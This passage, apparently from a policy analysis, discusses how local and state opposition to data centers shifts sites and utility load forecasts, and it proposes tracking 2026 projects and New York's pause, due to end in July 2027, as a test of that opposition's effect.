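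Local opposition is more likely to move data centers than to reduce their number, but a developer who loses a site with a grid connection may wait years for another. The effect on a utility's forecast could be large, because one county's vote can remove a gigawatt that the utility has begun building for and add it to a neighboring utility's forecast. State moratoria would matter more, particularly in Ohio or Virginia, where many data centers are already planned.

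The best test of whether opposition is slowing the industry as a whole would follow the projects announced in 2026 for at least two years, recording which rules apply to each project's land and whether cancelled projects reappear elsewhere. If opposition is having that effect, total construction starts should fall even while chips and grid connections remain available. New York's pause is due to end in July 2027, and the state's decision to extend it, or to lift it in return for guarantees on rates, would be the clearest sign yet of how much voters value rate protection.
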